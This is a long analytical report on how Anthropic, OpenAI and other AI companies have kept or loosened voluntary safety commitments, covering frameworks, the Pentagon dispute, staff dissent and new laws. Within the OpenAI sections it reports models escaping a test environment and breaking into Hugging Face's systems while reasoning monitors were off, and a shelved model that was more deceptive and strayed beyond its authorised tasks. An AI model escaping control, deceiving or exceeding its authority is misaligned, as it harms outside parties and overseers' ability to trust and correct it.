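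The angriest critics mostly agree that the old policy was unworkable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects their complaints that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was never going to keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Habryka argues that such assurances made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic and quietened its critics.

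Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He answers that the company could always revise the policy, and that people should judge a revision on its merits. He fears that companies will stop admitting mistakes if people treat every change as a betrayal.

Anthropic has the better case on the wording, because it had reserved the right to change its policy, as Google had with its weapons ban. It also explained its reasons at far greater length than Google did. But the problem of competition was already known when Anthropic published its first version. That same month METR, the non-profit that developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, suggested an exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic chose a narrower exception and added a footnote rejecting the excuse that others were dangerous too. People who took this as a firm promise had read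 it correctly, and they now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's use of the word "commit".

### Changes since February

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is the most useful change, because executives no longer have sole control over whether an optional review takes place.

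Anthropic also revised the policy's thresholds. In May it rewrote the one for the deadliest weapons, so that a model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. The February version required only that it give expert teams significant help. In July Anthropic specified that faster research alone does not cross the threshold for AI progress. A model that made Anthropic's researchers far more productive would not count if other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, unless it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and has been hard to define. The definition helps determine when an outside review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay apply.

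Anthropic also restricted who sees the full Risk Reports. In February it promised them to all staff with regular clearance. In July it changed this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly edited copy for the others, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

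Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The negotiations failed. In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

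The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. No US company had publicly received one before, according to CGTN (2026). Anthropic's lawyer told a court in May that such labels were typically for companies from adversary countries, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

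The government also had a serious argument. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that relies on a supplier's software has reason to worry if the supplier can change what the software will do.

According to a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington, the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of them, a supply chain risk designation, on 26 March. Kelley (2026) reports that in late August the court ruled it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The court noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with the company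 just after acting against it, which made a real fear of sabotage hard to believe.

On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

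The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, even though the California court struck down the parallel designation. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Axios had expected the government to appeal in California, so both decisions could still change.

### What keeping the limits shows

Anthropic kept its two limits while competitors, including Google, accepted terms allowing any lawful use. It risked its Pentagon contract and its sales to every Pentagon contractor. Keeping a promise despite that risk is better evidence of a company's intentions than most of the points in the White House scores, which companies could often earn by describing what they already did.

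The evidence covers only a small part of Anthropic's conduct, however. The company was willing to sell Claude to the military for almost every other use, and its refusal may have earned it goodwill among customers and staff. A long pause in development could cost far more than a $200 million contract. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the refusal and has more hope for a company taking a stand now than for a promise to take one later.

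The refusal also did little to stop the uses that Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Other companies weighing similar promises will have noticed that Anthropic suffered more for keeping its limits on surveillance and weapons, which led the government to blacklist it, than for dropping its promise to pause, which drew criticism.

### Who checks the new policy

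Under version 3.0, Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, explain where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess what Anthropic left out of the public version, and whether any of it is relevant to their disagreements, without revealing it. Readers could then learn that the omitted passages mattered, even though they would not see them.

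Anthropic calls this an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help create both, for instance by committing to work with such organisations. In the meantime, they write, the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". A critical review would not bind Anthropic, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

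The Roadmap's first results are also hard to judge from outside. In April Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching research projects on unconventional security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way, which was sensible because launching a project does not make the weights safer. Because the report is internal, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for its quality.

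A long and costly pause would be much easier to recognise. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone, as a warning to others, could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time. Mowshowitz expected the company to keep releasing models in almost any circumstances, and promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

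## OpenAI's promises about safety resources and staff dissent

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made promises that are harder to check than a long pause at Anthropic would be. They cover how much computing power its safety researchers would get, how freely its staff could criticise it, and who would control it. Much of the evidence comes from current and former employees, some of them anonymous, and documents or OpenAI's own statements confirm only part of what these employees allege.

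### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike to find ways of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. OpenAI warned that such a system might kill or enslave people and admitted that it did not know how to control one. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Testing safety methods on large models takes a lot of computing power.

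Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into other research. Days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised compute. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

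OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied jointly to Leike in a post by Brockman, preserved in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They thanked Leike and defended the company's general strategy, including its work on raising awareness of AI's risks. They gave no figure for the team's compute. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to devoting at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

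OpenAI had some basis for counting work outside one team, because the 2023 announcement dedicated the compute to a research problem that other groups could also work on. But "safety efforts" covers much more than controlling a superintelligence. It could include stopping ChatGPT from producing harmful content, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell the product.

Even OpenAI's internal records might not show whether it kept the original promise, because the promise can be read in more than one way. Suppose a company makes the same pledge when it has 100 units of compute, and its capacity then doubles every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. A fifth of the original amount is 20 units. The company could reserve 20 units for safety throughout the four years, or it could provide the equivalent of 20 units running for a single year, at any point in that period.

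| How the company reads its pledge | Safety's share of compute in the first year | Safety's share over all four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units reserved throughout | 20% | 5.3% |
| One year's use of 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.3% |
| One year's use of 20 units, all in the fourth year | 0% | 1.3% |

All three readings fit the wording. Under the third, researchers who received nothing for three years could not show that the company had broken its word. It is also unclear whether "secured" covers chips that a company has ordered but not received. The growth rate in the example is plausible. According to Futurism, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and plans to have 30 by 2030, an average increase of about 74% a year.

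OpenAI closed the team ten months into a four-year promise that runs until July 2027. The claim that the team received far less than the promised fifth rests mainly on anonymous sources, but there are several of them, their accounts match Leike's public complaint, and OpenAI has not published figures to contradict them. A yearly schedule and a published account of what the researchers used would have removed most of the doubt, but OpenAI provided neither.

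OpenAI described the danger from AI as existential when it made the promise. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think fears of AI threatening humanity are overhyped, and they may not see the team's end as a great loss.

### Agreements that barred criticism

In the same August 2024 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. Until that May, the company's exit agreements had discouraged departing staff from doing so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the clauses, in which a departing employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone in a way likely to harm its reputation, and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach.

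Because a derogatory statement can be true, a former member of the superalignment team could have broken the agreement by accurately telling a journalist that the team lacked compute. The ban had no end date and also covered revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned.

Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI soon wrote to release former employees from them. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not in future. The journalist who exposed the agreements was confident that OpenAI had released the great majority of signatories. However, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the message and might have to ask for a release. OpenAI did not release those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them, including Sutskever.

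US senators then asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of punishing critics, such as excluding them from the events where employees can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel equity, which did not answer the question. Employees who could be barred from selling their shares still have a reason to stay quiet, even if they keep the shares.

The agreements and their withdrawal are well documented. Publicity clearly had an effect, since OpenAI had used the terms for years and dropped them soon after outsiders learned of them.

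Other complaints from that year are harder to verify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher, says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 partly because he warned the board about weak security (relayed in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). *OpenAI #8* also covers an open letter calling for ways for employees to act when a company endangers safety. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a chilling effect on publishing research about risks, and that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

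### Warnings before the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

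The New York Times saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning is good. Only the two employees' word supports the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards as a result. Part of their concern turned out to be justified. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticised OpenAI's restructuring. This does not prove that acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in, because the employees may have been writing about other tests.

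OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (Yang, 2026). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere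 under strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain its model weights.

In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Finding the device partly supports that claim, but prosecutors also say the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, the kind of easy access employees had complained about. The case has not gone to trial.

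In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. If this is right, it took several years and a serious incident for the company to come to share at least some of its employees' concerns.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

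OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations. It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

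The researchers responded in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Their accounts differ because OpenAI's complaints about them apparently differed:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected, in a conversation and not in writing, to how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
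- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

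All three deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that was supposedly harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't determine who is right. Mishandling confidential information is an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish its evidence. Wang confirms that she still had access she no longer needed, but says she was not responsible for the failure to remove it. According to the letter, internal policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time". If so, the rules may have been less clear than OpenAI suggests, at least for Korbak. It is suspicious that OpenAI dismissed two people who had investigated its most embarrassing incident so soon after METR reported on it in late August, but the timing does not establish a motive.

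The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the facts. Researchers there now know that a colleague lost his job after working with an outside auditor, but not which rule he broke. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without discussing their case.

OpenAI also appears to tolerate some public argument by its staff. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 about being able to control the pace of AI development, and that OpenAI endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. But a letter that management endorses is a weak test of openness to dissent. The emails about monitoring were a stronger test, because acting on them might have delayed a release.

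### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. The stated mission of both was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in all areas, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

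The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after securing 20 concessions. These are more than voluntary commitments, because OpenAI made them to legal authorities in return for something it wanted. The attorneys general also resemble the accountability forum that Bovens describes, since OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly and California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

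The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can order the corporation to reduce a risk or halt a release. The restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits, which was meant to stop investors from capturing most of the gains if OpenAI became extremely powerful. In exchange, the nonprofit received shares that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

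Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said that nobody had resisted. His sworn testimony is evidence that safety oversight changed OpenAI's schedule, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

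It is less clear that the nonprofit could withstand a determined corporation. As of September, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had not yet named another director who would serve only the nonprofit, though it had until late October to do so. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

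Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the 20 concessions and judged OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight. It had doubts about five and found two not yet due. It opposed the restructuring, so it had little reason to be lenient. For the eight presumed cases, it could only assume that OpenAI was doing what it had agreed to do, because important documents, such as the agreement on what staff and money the corporation gives the nonprofit, are not public.

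### A framework that can move with rivals

The current version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025 and sets two levels of dangerous ability in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have such safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

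The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this change to growing competitive pressure. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception the year before. OpenAI's own conditions require it to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

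A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents less harm and still inconveniences honest users. But the clause also makes the required strength of OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to 60% and still be stronger than the rival. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it would at least let outsiders challenge that judgement.

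In August 2026, OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have cyber abilities at the framework's Critical level. It paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that the run had resumed by 28 August.

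The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, though it was short. The company had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the text was 16 months old and contained no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had always intended to add them before any model became that capable. Instead, it had to work them out when it already had such a model. Not For Private Gain describes the measures as "improvised at the moment of need".

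In May 2026 OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow it, but not for failing to follow the older *Preparedness Framework*. However, OpenAI promises less in the new framework. The *Preparedness Framework* commits it to working with outside evaluators, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also mainly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one includes those it uses only internally.

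OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company has an obvious reason to keep ambitious plans out of a document that could get it fined, but outsiders are then justified in relying less on the promises it left out.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's best evidence of restraint came in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

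OpenAI withheld a finished product in a very competitive market, and no law is known to have required it to. The decision is therefore better evidence of a working safety process than any published framework, and it counts against the claim that OpenAI always puts speed first. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions would also have been risky to sell, especially two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it.

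OpenAI has also disclosed more about its failures than it had to. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These reports are more credible than a list of good practices because critics can use them against the company. But they cover only what OpenAI noticed and chose to describe, and it did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

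Altman has said OpenAI will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its power over directors, and the safety committee its right to stop a release, after a public offering. The committee's right depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

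## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the laws that followed

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks like the one Anthropic had adopted in 2023, and four more companies joined later. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Legislators in the United States and Europe have since written similar duties into law, so some companies now face fines for breaking policies they first wrote voluntarily.

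### What the signatories promised

The Seoul text that AGORA reproduces is fairly specific about what a framework must contain. Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company must explain how it chose those thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It must assess its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

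A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. If its tests find that a new model can do this, the company might add a filter and hire experts to try to get round it. If the experts still obtain working instructions, the company must hold the model back, and if nothing it tries reduces the risk, it must also stop developing the model. But the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filter is good enough. A definition at the end of the text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

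The signatories also endorsed a list of good practices that closely follows the White House commitments, including red-teaming, security for model weights and labels for AI-generated content. By endorsing the list, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, which had not signed the White House commitments, made similar promises.

### Who published a framework

METR keeps a list of the published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A copy from March 2025, just after the deadline, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

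| Status in March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

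xAI released its final version in August 2025, six months late, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The Midas Project (2025), a technology-industry watchdog, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. No company scored above a B-, and six received an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the same tracker's results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. The first two groups total ten, which is consistent with METR's list, where ten of the original 16 had published some kind of framework.

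METR's December 2025 list had the same 12 companies on it, and the same six had published nothing. At least two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Seoul commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

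The promise probably made a difference to the companies that did publish. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three, and by March 2025 there were 12. Some companies might have written a framework anyway, because customers and governments were beginning to expect one. But Naver, G42 and Cohere had never been prominent in debates about catastrophic risk, and it is hard to think of any reason besides the promise why they would all have published policies on it within months of one another. This is better evidence that a promise changed what companies did than anything in the White House scores, which counted what companies were already doing.

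### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 documents. All describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. They are less consistent on the central promise of Seoul. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

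Only six of the 20 signatories had published a policy with all three of the main parts they had agreed to: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's policy had none of these parts. METR checked only whether the parts were present, not how good they were.

Several of the six have since retreated. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. A framework that lets a company release a model above its own threshold because a competitor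 has already done so is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy such a model "at all".

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. They scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the largest risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Another is whether it pairs each danger sign with a required safeguard, so that a given test result triggers a given level of protection.

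Companies scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion. The researchers grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency between companies.

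Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because companies tended to set thresholds using words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most scored close to zero on plans for finding unknown risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive in charge of risk.

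The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since it rewards practices that the aviation and nuclear industries took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing provisions would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%, even though setting up an audit committee requires no advance in AI research.

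The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. A company with careful engineers and a thin document would score badly, and another could score well with thresholds far too high to catch anything. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check whether G42 was treated favourably.

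### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. The fourth edition of its index came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

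The table puts the grades beside SaferAI's scores. A dash means that the company was outside the study's scope.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
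| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The two studies broadly agree, but they are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, although its own panel did the grading. The studies also covered different versions of some documents. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite, and the institute graded it afterwards.

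Z.ai promised to publish a framework and did not, yet it has the same framework grade on this index as Alibaba Cloud, which never promised one. The panel gave both companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Panellists were most critical of the companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people, for which no company earned more than a D+. They also found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people do serious harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Developers sometimes paid the outsiders who tested their models.

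The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the panel more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators also reflect its own priorities, such as whether a company has endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence that Z.ai's chief executive signed. A company that considers such a ban misguided would lose credit over a policy disagreement, though with 37 indicators the effect is probably small.

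Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is fair for most of the world, but in California and the European Union companies already had legal duties by then. The institute itself notes that five companies were publishing fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

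### Models released ahead of their safety reports

In a few cases, companies have departed from what they had written. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a model card the following month.

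xAI's case is more troubling, because a limit that is dropped soon after a model exceeds it gives the public no protection. The draft framework xAI published for the Seoul deadline included specific limits on dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained those limits. The draft was not a commitment, and xAI still uses other numerical benchmarks.

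Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but it sets no date for publishing results, so Google could argue that it had complied. But the text has no exception for experimental releases, and people were already using the model.

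OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This lapse matters because a model can also cause harm inside a company, for instance by helping an employee steal secrets or by tampering with the company's code. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and the others may have done no better.

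### California, New York and the European Union

California was the first US state to make frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar. The EU's AI Act covers more companies and more kinds of harm. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice.

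| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The attorney general; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
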